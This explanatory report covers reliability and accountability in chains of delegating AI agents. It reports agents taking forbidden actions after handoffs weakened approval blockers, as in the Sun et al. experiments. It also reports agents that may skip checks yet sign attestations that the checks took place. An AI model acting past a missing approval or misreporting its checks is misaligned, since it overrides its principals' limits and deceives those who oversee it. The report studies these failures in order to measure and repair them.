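# Trust and Accountability in Delegation Chains: What Is Lost at Each Hop and When to Verify Again

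## What a delegation chain passes on

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work through a task in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine or a file store. Many agents can also pass part of a task to another agent, perhaps one run by a different company, which can pass part of its share to a third. A delegation chain is a sequence in which each party passes all or part of a task to the next. Such chains long predate AI. For example, a client hires a builder, who hires an electrician whose name the client may never learn.

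Suppose a buyer at a manufacturing firm asks agent A to review a supplier contract before the firm signs it. A plans the review and asks agent B to extract the obligations, listing who must deliver, who must pay, and who must indemnify whom (cover the other side's losses). Many clauses depend on other clauses or an annex, so B gives the cross-references to agent C. C returns its answer to B, B returns a list to A, and A writes the review. This example adapts one from *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026), in which an agent running on a small, cheap model produces fluent legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. No error message appears, and the wrong summary goes into the finished document.

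The buyer is the originator, the person or organisation whose task starts the chain. Each act of delegation is a hop, so this chain has three: buyer to A, A to B, and B to C. At each hop, a delegator gives a task to a delegatee, so B is A's delegatee and C's delegator. The message, summary or document that B writes for C to work from is a handoff.

### Task, permission, trust and accountability

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines delegation as both splitting a job into pieces and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. It also requires some means of establishing trust. In the contract review, four things pass along the chain.

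The most visible thing a chain passes on is the task, together with its limits. C never sees the buyer's request, only a handoff that B wrote from A's handoff. Much of the request can be left out without harm, since C doesn't need the buyer's deadline or preferred format. But every agent needs to know some details, such as that an amendment replaced half of the annex or that nobody may contact the supplier yet. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that a delegatee carries out without questioning them. They worry that a small misreading of intent can pass through many agents in a long chain, because each one simply forwards what it received.

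Delegators pass on permissions along with the task. The buyer lets A read the firm's contract folder, and C needs to read at least the contract to resolve a cross-reference. Permissions should follow the rule of attenuation, under which a delegatee may receive no more permission than its delegator holds and should receive only what the subtask needs. B might get read access to one contract and its annexes, and C to the same files or fewer.

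Trust passes down the chain less visibly. Trust here means how far one party relies on another for a given task without checking. The buyer chose to rely on A and probably doesn't know that C exists. But the review depends on C's reading of the annex, so the buyer relies on C too, without having decided to.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. It also passes back up the chain. In the scheme of Tomašev and colleagues, A has an agreement with B but none with B's subcontractor, C. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B to their agreement, and B cannot excuse itself by blaming C. B then seeks redress from C.

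Any one of these can fail while the others hold. C may have valid read-only access and open the right annex, but still assign the indemnity to the wrong party. The access log then shows no problem, although the answer is wrong. Or the answer may be right, but B kept no record of where it came from, so six months later nobody can tell who resolved clause 14. B may also save time by sharing its own login for the whole folder with C, which reads one file and answers correctly. No harm has been done yet, but permission has failed because C has more access than it needs, and somebody who hijacks C could use that access to do damage. A fourth case is harder to classify. C resolves every reference correctly in a superseded version of the annex because B's handoff left out the amendment, so the answer is out of date even though C did the job it was given.

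Trust can also be too low. If A redoes all of C's work even though C is nearly always right, the delegation saves A no effort.

Because the four are independent, a finding about one is weak evidence about the rest. Tighter permissions will not correct a misread clause, and a complete log of who did what does not by itself oblige anyone to pay for the error.

### Trust, reputation and the word of another agent

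Reputation is the shared record of an agent's past performance, while trust is one delegator's judgement of that agent for one task. Tomašev and colleagues similarly treat reputation as a public, verifiable history and trust as a private judgement that depends on context. People often use the two words interchangeably, and in a chain the confusion does real harm. An agent with an excellent record can still fall short of what a high-stakes job demands. If B has extracted obligations from two thousand routine purchase orders with few complaints, A might reasonably accept B's list unchecked for an order of office chairs but refuse, on the strength of the same record, to do so for a contract with unlimited liability.

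A record can also become outdated. Mittal points out that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's public description. The agent then has a reputation that, in effect, a different agent earned.

Once a chain has a second agent, it also matters whether trust is functional, meaning trust in an agent to do a task, or referral, meaning trust in its judgement of other agents. A needs functional trust in B to accept B's own extraction of the obligations, and referral trust in B to accept its choice of C. B may read contracts well but judge other readers poorly. Tomašev and colleagues note, in discussing permissions, that an agent may be capable of a task and still know too little to evaluate whether another agent is capable or trustworthy. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before passing on any permissions.

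When A does take B's word about C, it can discount the recommendation, giving it less weight the less it trusts B as a recommender. If A has little referral trust in B, even warm praise for C should count for little, however good B's own work is. A can easily make the mistake of discounting by B's score for extracting obligations, as if that score measured B's skill in choosing helpers.

Verification is a check of a result, a permission or an agent's competence against evidence. An attestation is a signed statement that a check took place or that a fact holds. The two are easy to confuse because agents further up a chain often receive only the attestation. Tomašev and colleagues describe a scheme in which B monitors C and sends A a short, cryptographically signed report, for instance that the subtask is complete with a quality score of 0.87. A monitors B's ability to monitor C instead of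 monitoring C directly.

The signature shows A that the report came from B and that nobody altered it on the way. It is no evidence that 0.87 was the right score or that B checked C's answer carefully. To address this, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. That would give A better grounds for referral trust in B, but nobody except B would have examined C's answer on this contract.

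A re-verification is a fresh check later in the chain that does not rely on an earlier agent's word. A could open the annex and read the indemnity clause, or give the clause to an unrelated agent and compare the answers. But Mittal notes that agents with common training data and similar prompts often make the same mistake on the same input, so their agreement may prove little. Failures that tend to occur together are called correlated failures. If A holds back the review until the fresh check has passed, that point in the work is a checkpoint.

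The line between attesting and re-verifying can blur slightly when an attestation includes what others need to repeat the check. Mittal, for example, wants whoever evaluates an agent to publish the benchmark, the random seed and a reproducible transcript. But until someone repeats the check, A has only accepted a statement. Every hop in a chain can therefore add a signature even though only one party has ever examined the evidence.

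### What agents advertise about themselves

This is urgent because two open standards now make it easy to connect A, B and C without one team building them together and testing them as a unit. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) handles communication between independent agents, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), which reports that A2A joined MCP under one foundation in August 2026. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) counts over 150 supporting organisations and lists uses in production, including Huawei's phone assistant handing long-running tasks to agents inside apps. The foundation is promoting its own project, and its list gives no figures for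 how many tasks are delegated or how long the chains are. It describes agents reading one another's descriptions and delegating tasks "without a human brokering the handoff".

A2A treats the called agent as opaque. The caller can't see that agent's tools, memory, model or plan, as Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers. The caller receives the agent's card, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through. When A delegates to B this way, most of A's information about B comes from B's card.

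An agent card is a structured file that the agent's provider publishes. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, the card lists one or more skills, each with an identifier, name, description and keywords. A skill may also have example prompts, the media types it accepts and returns, and security requirements. There is no standard field for how often the agent performs a task correctly. The reference defines a skill as behaviour that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but doesn't quantify "likely". Tomašev and colleagues say the card also lists pricing and verifiers, but the Google Cloud reference has no field for either.

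MCP tool descriptions have the same gap. A tool definition includes a name, a description, an input format and, optionally, an output format. It may also include annotations, which do describe behaviour. A post on the project's blog lists four yes-or-no hints, including whether a tool only reads data and whether it may destroy data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification does not guarantee that the hints are accurate, and it requires the calling software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The caller must therefore establish that the server is trusted before relying on the annotations.

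A provider can sign an A2A card to protect against somebody swapping the address on it. Ghumare notes in the second part of his guide that a caller who has verified the signature must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. A2A also has no standard registry of agents and no shared meaning for skill names. If B's card offers "obligation extraction", A must work out for itself whether that covers indemnities in an annex.

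Mittal argues that these omissions create what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. An unreliable provider can publish the same card as easily as a reliable one. Callers who cannot tell them apart give both the same average level of trust, so careful work earns no reward and providers stop investing in it. The argument is theoretical, and Mittal reports no measurements from a live network. It applies most strongly to a caller that has only the card, and less to a delegator that remembers how B did last time. Both protocols also let providers add further fields. Even so, A can learn from a card how to call B but gets almost no basis for predicting whether the answer will be correct.

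Mittal calls the resulting failure "confident-wrong", meaning that the result is fluent and well-formed but incorrect, and shows no sign of doubt. Software can detect a crash or a timeout and retry, but B, A and the buyer can't tell a confident-wrong list of obligations from a correct one by looking at it.

### The question in testable form

Whether everything in a delegation chain fades with distance, and whether trust in particular falls by a fixed amount per hop, are empirical questions. If each hop loses a tenth of the original trust, none is left after ten hops. If each hop loses a tenth of what remains, about 35 per cent is left. There may also be no steady rate, because one careless handoff causes most of the loss and the other hops are harmless. The usual first estimate of a chain's reliability is the product of its hops' success rates, which also rests on an assumption about how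 failures combine.

The testable questions are which of the four things weaken with each hop, by how much, and what restores them. Each of the four needs its own definition of "weaken".

| What passes along the chain | What counts as a loss | What an investigator could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Task and its limits | A requirement that matters goes missing or changes in a handoff | Share of the originator's requirements that reach the agent that needs them; share of final answers that are correct |
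| Permission | A delegatee holds more than its delegator does, or more than the subtask needs | Excess access at each hop |
| Trust | A delegator relies on a delegatee more, or less, than its performance warrants | Gap between expected and actual success |
| Accountability | No identifiable party must answer for an outcome | Share of bad outcomes for which someone must answer |

Unlike the other things a chain passes on, permission is supposed to shrink on the way down, and the problem is that it stays too large. Accountability may not decline gradually. One missing agreement between B and C could cut it off at that hop, even if the arrangements elsewhere are sound, which is why some proposals put contractual stops (liability firebreaks) at chosen points in a chain.

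A fair test would give the same task to chains of different lengths and to a single agent. Without the single agent, an experimenter could blame the handoffs for errors caused by the difficulty of the contract. The test would also have to hold the underlying models fixed, or errors made by a weak C would look like the effect of a third hop.

Verifying clause 14 again might restore confidence in it to the level it would have had without delegation, or it might catch only some of the errors, so that confidence still declines but more slowly. Even a perfect check of the clause leaves the other entries in the table unchanged, so C may still hold B's login to the whole contract folder.

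## Estimating the reliability of a whole chain

Suppose the buyer in the contract review knows that A, B and C each get 85 per cent of such jobs right. The usual estimate of how often the finished review will be right is the product of the three figures.

### The product rule

The multiplication starts from a probability rule that always holds. If the review needs correct work from all three agents, its chance of being right is the product of three probabilities: that C resolves the cross-references correctly, that B extracts the obligations correctly given that C was right, and that A writes a correct review given that B and C were both right.

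The buyer doesn't know the two conditional chances and uses the agents' overall success rates instead. This assumes that B does equally well whether or not C has misread the annex. When failures are independent in this sense, a chain's reliability is the product of its hops' reliabilities, r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ. Three hops at 0.85 give 0.614. Mittal uses these figures to show how badly a chain of decent agents can do.

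Small failure rates add up too. If each step has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at the 69th step, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the rule to clinical workflows, using a measured success rate of 97.08 per cent for calls between components. At that rate, five calls in a row would all succeed about 86 per cent of the time, and ten about 74 per cent. The paper presents these figures only as illustrations, because one outage can make several calls fail at once, while retries and human staff can recover from other failures.

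In economics, Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used a version of the rule to explain why firms stop growing. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his definition of control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If that fraction is *a* at every level, a firm with *n* levels carries out *aⁿ⁻¹* of the top manager's intentions. In the 2015 paper's example, 90 per cent of the instructions survive the first handover and 95 per cent of those survive the second, which leaves 85.5 per cent. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had eighteen people redraw an owl, each from the previous person's sketch, and ended up with a recognisable cat.

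Williamson's fraction measures the share of the buyer's requirements that survives each hop, which differs slightly from a success rate. If that share is 85 per cent, every review meets about 61 per cent of the requirements after three hops. If 85 per cent is instead the chance that each hop is entirely right, about 61 per cent of reviews are perfect and the rest contain a mistake. A buyer would notice the problem much sooner in the first case, because every review falls short.

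Williamson also assumed that nothing further down the chain makes up for a loss. Marris and Mueller, two later critics, argued that good monitoring could stop errors from compounding. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. The critics have a better case when the delegatee has information besides the message. For example, B can open the contract, see that A's handoff names the wrong annex, and use the right one.

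### Where the failures fall

Suppose three agents in a chain each fail on 150 of 1,000 contracts. If the failures are independent, some coincide by chance, and 386 reviews contain at least one. If no two agents fail on the same contract, 450 reviews contain a failure and the chain's reliability is 0.55. If all three fail on the same 150 contracts, the chain's reliability is 0.85, the same as a single agent's.

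The lower figure follows from Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Mittal suggests it as a conservative planning bound because it doesn't assume independence. But the buyer's three success rates are consistent with a chain reliability anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and the lower bound soon becomes useless for longer chains. With seven hops at 0.85, the failure chances add up to 1.05, so the lower bound is zero. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the general condition: with m components, the lower bound is zero whenever their average reliability is below 1 − 1/m.

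Correlated failure moves the reliability of a plain chain up towards 0.85. If an annex is so badly drafted that all three agents fail on it, the buyer loses one review, whereas three unrelated slips can spoil three. *Maat* (2026), a proposal for rule-based checks between agents, calls the product rule "useful only as intuition" and warns that later agents can amplify an early defect. In one of its examples, an invented discount leads to an incorrect invoice. This warning is compatible with the higher reliability, because a wrong review counts as one failure however many errors it contains. Amplification can therefore raise the damage from each failure without making failures more frequent.

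The product rule was much too pessimistic in one direct test. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on workflows of up to 20 dependent subtasks, in which a model calls software services, recovers from problems such as an expired login, and reports a result. On 20-subtask workflows, the models' pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their pass rates on the separate subtasks.

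Some of that gap comes from the way the benchmark works. A long workflow has one final goal, and the grader checks only the earlier steps that goal depends on. The designers kept these dependencies sparse, so a model could often pass without completing all 20 subtasks. A single agent also did each workflow, with no handoffs. Among workflows that at least one model passed, 77 per cent of the failed runs did the work correctly and failed only in delivering the answer. A delegation chain has a delivery at every hop, so this result is less reassuring than the 33 points suggest.

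No general theory yet predicts where in the range a given chain's reliability will fall. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists sequential pipelines and hierarchical delegation among the structures that still need such a theory.

### Shared models and weak second opinions

Overlapping failures help a plain chain but do harm when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the overlap by running 18,000 tasks through a two-agent handoff. They registered their hypotheses in advance and scored the results by fixed rules instead of using a model as judge. When both agents were instances of the same model, both failed on 90.0 per cent of the tasks on which at least one failed.

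Some of this overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistake. The association fell significantly when the researchers gave one agent a different model, which is better evidence of shared weaknesses. Choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce the association significantly further.

For a rough estimate, assume the 90 per cent also applies to two agents that are each right 85 per cent of the time. As a chain, the pair would be right about 84 per cent of the time, so the product rule's 72 per cent is too low. If the second agent is a backup, the main risk is that both fail together. That would happen on about 14 per cent of tasks, while independence predicts about 2 per cent, so a buyer who assumes independence would greatly overestimate the protection a backup provides.

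Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared answers from over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points there and seven on a second leaderboard. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across developers and architectures. If that pattern still holds, a buyer who picks the two best models available may get two that make many of the same mistakes.

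The same thing happens with legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but majority voting could not identify which models were right.

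*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of models is equivalent to, using the formula k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 when deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so they were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent if their votes had been independent. The nine include GPT-4o and other models that are now old, and sentence pairs are very different from contracts. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reaches a similar result with ten open-weight models, whose votes amount to 3.51 independent ones even when all ten agree.

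An agent is an even worse reviewer of its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images and hid who had written them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. So A gains little by asking a second copy of B to approve B's list. A check that uses different evidence would be better, such as a short program that looks up every clause number in the annex.

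### Adding a check to each hop

Mittal extends the product rule to chains with checks. Suppose a hop is right with probability r and a check catches and repairs a share v of its errors. The work that leaves the hop is wrong only if the agent erred and the check missed it, which has probability (1 − r)(1 − v). The hop's reliability is therefore 1 − (1 − r)(1 − v). With r = 0.85 and an assumed v of 0.8, each hop's reliability is 0.97, and a chain of three such hops has a reliability of 0.913.

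Mittal defines v as the share of errors that the check catches, and the formula is correct only if every caught error is repaired. Many checks reject faulty work without repairing it. At one hop, such a check passes the 85 per cent of work that is right and the 3 per cent that is wrong but goes unnoticed, and rejects the other 12 per cent. Accepted work is then right 96.6 per cent of the time (0.85 / 0.88), but the buyer gets no more correct reviews than before.

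| Three hops at 0.85, each check catching 80% of errors | Right review delivered | Wrong review delivered | Work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 61.4% | 38.6% | 0% |
| Check repairs what it catches | 91.3% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Check only rejects | 61.4% | 6.7% | 31.9% |
| Check rejects, agent retries until it passes | 90.1% | 9.9% | 0% |

All four rows assume independent failures and a check that never rejects correct work. For a contract with unlimited liability, the buyer may well prefer the third row to the second, because a stopped review at least prompts somebody to look. The fourth row also assumes that every retry has the same 85 per cent chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 90.5 per cent of edits by SWE-agent, a program that edits code, eventually succeed, but only 57.2 per cent do after a failed edit. Some of that drop may reflect harder tasks.

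*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives a fuller formula that separates catching errors from fixing them and accounts for checks that break correct work. The check flags a share c of errors, and the agent fixes a share x of those. The check also wrongly flags a share f of correct work, and needless correction breaks a share b of that. If the hop's reliability was r before the check, it becomes r(1 − fb) + (1 − r)cx.

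With invented rates of c = 0.8, x = 0.7, f = 0.1 and b = 0.3, checking raises a hop's reliability from 0.85 to about 0.91. Three such hops together have a reliability of 0.75, well below the 0.913 given by the simpler formula. The same check lowers a hop's reliability from 0.98 to about 0.96, because the few errors it fixes are outnumbered by the correct results it spoils. At these rates, checking lowers the reliability of any agent that is right more than about 95 per cent of the time.

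A second or third check at the same hop adds less than the first. Han (2026) explains in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that some errors fool a given kind of checker more easily than others, and these are the ones that get past the first check, leaving a harder set for the second. In Han's worked example, half the answers start out right, each check catches 70 per cent of errors on average, and the verdicts of any two checks on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8 per cent of the answers accepted after five checks would be right. The correlated model gives 95.3 per cent, which means about twenty times as many wrong answers among those accepted.

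Reliability also has a ceiling if there are errors the checker can never catch. If a hop is correct 85 per cent of the time and the checker cannot detect a tenth of its errors, no number of checks can raise the accuracy of accepted work above 98.3 per cent. If the checker also rejects some correct work, further checks can even lower that accuracy. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, but it assumes little more than that some errors are harder to detect than others.

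### Signed evidence of checks

So far, every check has been made by somebody who actually looked at the work. In a long chain, the originator mostly has to trust that this happened. Tomašev and colleagues propose a recursive scheme that follows the contracts between agents. B checks C's answer, builds it into its own list, and sends A the list along with the signed attestations it has collected. A then checks B's own work and B's signed evidence that it checked C. With more agents, each one does the same for the agent directly below it.

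The framework is inconsistent about who signs. In the monitoring scheme described earlier, B signs the report on C, whereas in the discussion of verification, A looks at an attestation that C signed and B passed on. C's signature shows that C stands by its answer, but it gives A no reason to think B examined that answer. The scheme needs at least B's signature, which has the limits already described.

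An example illustrates how those limits can affect a whole chain. Suppose C hands one table in the annex to a fourth agent, D, so that the chain has four hops and four checks, and each check is really made and truthfully reported with probability 0.95. If lapses are independent, all four attestations are sound with probability 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. In roughly one review in five, at least one check on the record didn't happen or didn't find what the record says, but the buyer sees the same valid signatures as in the other reviews.

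The 0.81 is the chance that the record of checks is accurate, not the chance that the review is right. If a missing check catches nothing and a real one repairs 80 per cent of errors, the reliability of the four-hop chain falls only from about 0.89 to 0.86. That average drop is tolerable, but the chain is much less reliable on tasks where the lapses coincide. Tomašev and colleagues note that competition on price and speed gives agents a reason to avoid expensive checks, and that pressure could act on every agent in the chain at the same time. If all four skip the check on a task, reliability falls to 0.85⁴, or 0.52, the same as in a chain with no checks, even though all four have signed for them.

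### What a practitioner can measure

r is the easiest input to measure. A can give B a set of contracts with known answers and count how many B gets right, but the set needs to be large. If B gets 85 out of 100 right, its true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.91, and cubing those limits gives a three-hop reliability between roughly 0.45 and 0.75. With a sample of that size, sampling error matters as much as whether the hops are independent.

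Someone who controls the whole chain can run it end to end on the test set instead of multiplying the reliabilities of the hops. This method is better where it is available, because the result already includes any correlation between errors and any recovery from them.

Where a full run is too expensive, records of which agents succeed on the same task will narrow the bounds. If A and B are both right on the same 80 per cent of tasks and C is right on 85 per cent, the chain's reliability must lie between 0.65 and 0.80, instead of between 0.55 and 0.85. Bhardwaj and colleagues generalise this into a method that finds the lowest reliability consistent with the measured overlaps. On data from a four-stage system, adding four more measurements to the first ten raised the guaranteed reliability from 0.25 to 0.41. They advise against fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence instead,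 because if the model has the wrong form, more data only makes the user more certain of a wrong answer.

The catch rate v is harder to estimate because only B's errors can be used to measure it, and the 100 test contracts contain 15 of them. If a check catches 12, its measured rate is 0.8, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.93. Han stresses that the errors must also be B's own, since a checker that easily finds planted mistakes may still miss the kind B makes. Two separate verdicts on each error are enough for a first estimate of how correlated the checks are. False alarms and breakage are easier to estimate, since B's correct work provides 85 cases.

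In an open network, A still has to guess other inputs. A can't test C if B hasn't disclosed that C exists, and can't judge whether B and C are likely to fail together without knowing which models they run on.

The 0.95 for honest reporting is the least well-supported number. It describes how B behaves when A isn't looking, which A can't learn from B's signed reports. A could estimate it by redoing a random sample of the checks B claims to have made, but that requires access to C's work, which A often doesn't have.

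## Finding what handoffs lose or hide

A success rate shows how often a hop fails, but not what was lost. In the contract review, B's list might contain a wrong liability cap that nobody further up the chain can recognise as wrong. Or C might warn that the legal department hasn't approved the annex, but the warning could reach A as a passing remark. Experiments published in 2026 measured the first problem by sending false figures through a chain, and the second by sending notices of missing approvals.

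### How a false figure becomes harder to spot

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. A Researcher extracts figures from a company's filings with the US financial regulator. An Analyst computes ratios and yearly changes from those figures, a Writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Only the Researcher sees the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model.

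The chain worked through 140 questions about real filings. After the Researcher finished each one, a script falsified two or three figures in its output, 346 in all. The script moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15 to 40 per cent, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Two detectors then examined every agent's output. One was the larger model GPT-4o, acting as an auditor. It couldn't see the filings, so it had to rely on plausibility. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones.

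| Share of the 346 false figures detected | GPT-4o judge | Number-matching program | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| In the Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| In the Writer's prose | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| In the Reviewer's final report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion but appears in the Researcher's output as $71.2 billion. At this point, anyone with the filing can compare the two numbers. The Analyst then uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent rise on the year before, which a reader can check only by finding the previous year's cost and redoing the calculation. The Writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The false figure now looks more believable because it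 comes with a cause and a conclusion. The Reviewer finds the report internally consistent and approves it.

The same could happen to the buyer. Suppose C misreads a liability cap of €1.2 million as €2.1 million in a contract worth €3 million. B then lists the cap as 70 per cent of the contract's value, when it is 40 per cent, and A writes that the supplier has accepted most of the risk, a claim the buyer can't look up in the annex.

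The judge's detection rate fell by 11.6 points at the first hop and 7.2 at the second, but by only 2.3 at the last, or about eight of the 346 figures. The number-matching program did slightly better on the Reviewer's report than on the Writer's prose. If the judge's rate had fallen by the same proportion at every hop, each hop would have kept about 89 per cent of the rate before it, but the three hops kept 84, 88 and 96 per cent. The Reviewer only edited the text, whereas the Analyst and the Writer changed the form of the information. So what an agent does to its input seems to matter more than how many agents have handled it.

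Some of the fall in detection may be harmless, because a detector also misses a false figure when the Writer has left it out. Singh and Pawar count 82 false figures, or 23.7 per cent, as surviving undetected because neither detector found them in the final report. But when they ran the chain on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no checks, only 60.7 per cent of the false figures were still in the final report. The Writer dropped most of the others when it condensed the analysis. A conclusion based on a false figure can remain in the report after the figure is gone, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happened.

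The paper also claims that every false figure was detectable in the Researcher's output. Its own results contradict this, since both detectors missed eight of them there. However, no false figure escaped both detectors at all four stages.

GPT-4o is an old model, so a newer judge would probably catch more. Qwen3.5-397B, the best of four other models that Singh and Pawar tried, caught 87.0 per cent of the false figures in the Researcher's output. They estimate that it would catch 60 to 65 per cent in the final report, but they didn't test this. Even a very good judge would miss some errors, because a 13 per cent error in a large company's costs is plausible to somebody who can't see the filing. The four models caught 49 to 86 per cent of the false dollar amounts, compared with 71 to 98 per cent of the false percentages, which more often looked absurd. Access to the source therefore helps more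 than a better judge. So does checking earlier, since the same number-matching program removed far more errors when it ran between agents than when it ran only at the end.

### When a condition is mentioned but no longer binds

A handoff also has to carry conditions, such as "don't send the review to the supplier until legal has approved the annex". The next agent can read about the missing approval, mention it in its own notes, and send the review anyway.

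Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, distinguish two ways a handoff can preserve information. Information has "semantic availability" if it is still in the handoff, and "operational preservation" if it still restricts what the next agent may do. In their example, a reviewer notices that nobody has approved sharing a vendor summary outside the firm. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

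They divide a binding condition, which they call a blocker, into four parts: an instruction to stop, the missing prerequisite, who can supply it, and a fallback the agent may use in the meantime. For the buyer's review, these would be "do not send", "legal approval of the annex", "the head of legal", and "request approval and wait".

In each run of the experiment, a reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a second model call wrote the handoff, and an executor chose an action from a fixed list. The executor saw the handoff and the goal but not the underlying policy. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 runs, which covered six model configurations. Nobody granted any approval during the runs, so any weakening of the blocker came from the handoff. Sun and colleagues call a blocker deactivated if the handoff omits it, postpones it, presents it as only a caveat,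 or drops parts that the executor needs.

| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on all four parts directly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Compressed the record but kept its fixed fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Cited a similar case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Put an existing plan ahead of the blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeatedly described the matter as low-risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
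| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed the record over several simulated hops | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Ownership deferral, the paper's term for leaving the approval to the next agent, deactivated fewer blockers than multihop compression but led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. In one of the paper's examples, a note in the system's memory looks like permission, but nobody in particular is made responsible for obtaining approval. The results don't establish why deferral is so much more dangerous than compression, but they show that an auditor can't judge how dangerous a handoff is by how much it leaves out.

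The executor's instructions also affect the last column. Sun and colleagues told it to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let caveats stop it, so a more suspicious agent would presumably take fewer forbidden actions. Results also varied widely between models. Averaged over all conditions, one configuration of DeepSeek's V4 Pro took a forbidden action in 58.3 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.4 mini took none, even though 22.7 per cent of the handoffs in its runs had deactivated the blocker.

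In the test that produced the 97.2 per cent figure, a single model call wrote out an imagined series of stages and then the final handoff, so the figure does not show the effect of a real long chain. A smaller set of tests varied the number of imagined hops, with 48 runs for each version. A light summary with one hop deactivated a quarter of the blockers and led to no forbidden actions, while an ordinary handoff with two hops deactivated all of them and led to forbidden actions in 54.2 per cent of runs. The rate of forbidden actions was 83.3 per cent with three hops and 79.2 per cent with four.

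Those versions differed in format too, and the two longest presented delivery as something everyone had agreed on. Nobody can separate the effect of the extra hops from that of the wording, so the experiment gives no rate of loss per hop. Its tasks were artificial, with fixed permissions and a short list of actions.

Part of the scoring relied on models' reports about the handoffs they had written. As a check, five other models judged 240 of the handoffs without knowing how the researchers had produced or scored them. The majority judgment matched the original scoring 93 per cent of the time on whether the blocker could still guide action, but only 65 per cent on whether the handoff preserved who was responsible. The overall finding is therefore more reliable than any figure about the responsible person.

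### Repairing the record or warning the reader

The damage was easy to reverse when the original blocker was still on file. Sun and colleagues gave 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, to each of two executors, which chose a forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. When they inserted all four parts of the blocker into the same handoffs, forbidden actions fell to 0.0 per cent. The executors recognised the blocker 99.2 per cent of the time, up from 6.2 per cent.

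This full repair also replaced the action that the handoff recommended, so the executors may have been following better advice, but that can't be the whole explanation. In another version, the researchers left out the fallback and did not replace the recommended action, and the executors still took no forbidden actions.

A related test repaired freshly written handoffs by adding one part at a time. Without any repair, executors chose a forbidden action 81.2 per cent of the time. Naming the missing prerequisite only lowered the rate to 73.4 per cent. Naming the responsible authority lowered it to 21.9 per cent, giving a fallback to 10.9 per cent, and an explicit instruction to stop to zero. A handoff that notes "legal approval outstanding" may therefore do little unless it also tells the next agent not to proceed. Multihop compression had lost or weakened that instruction in 86 per cent of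 handoffs.

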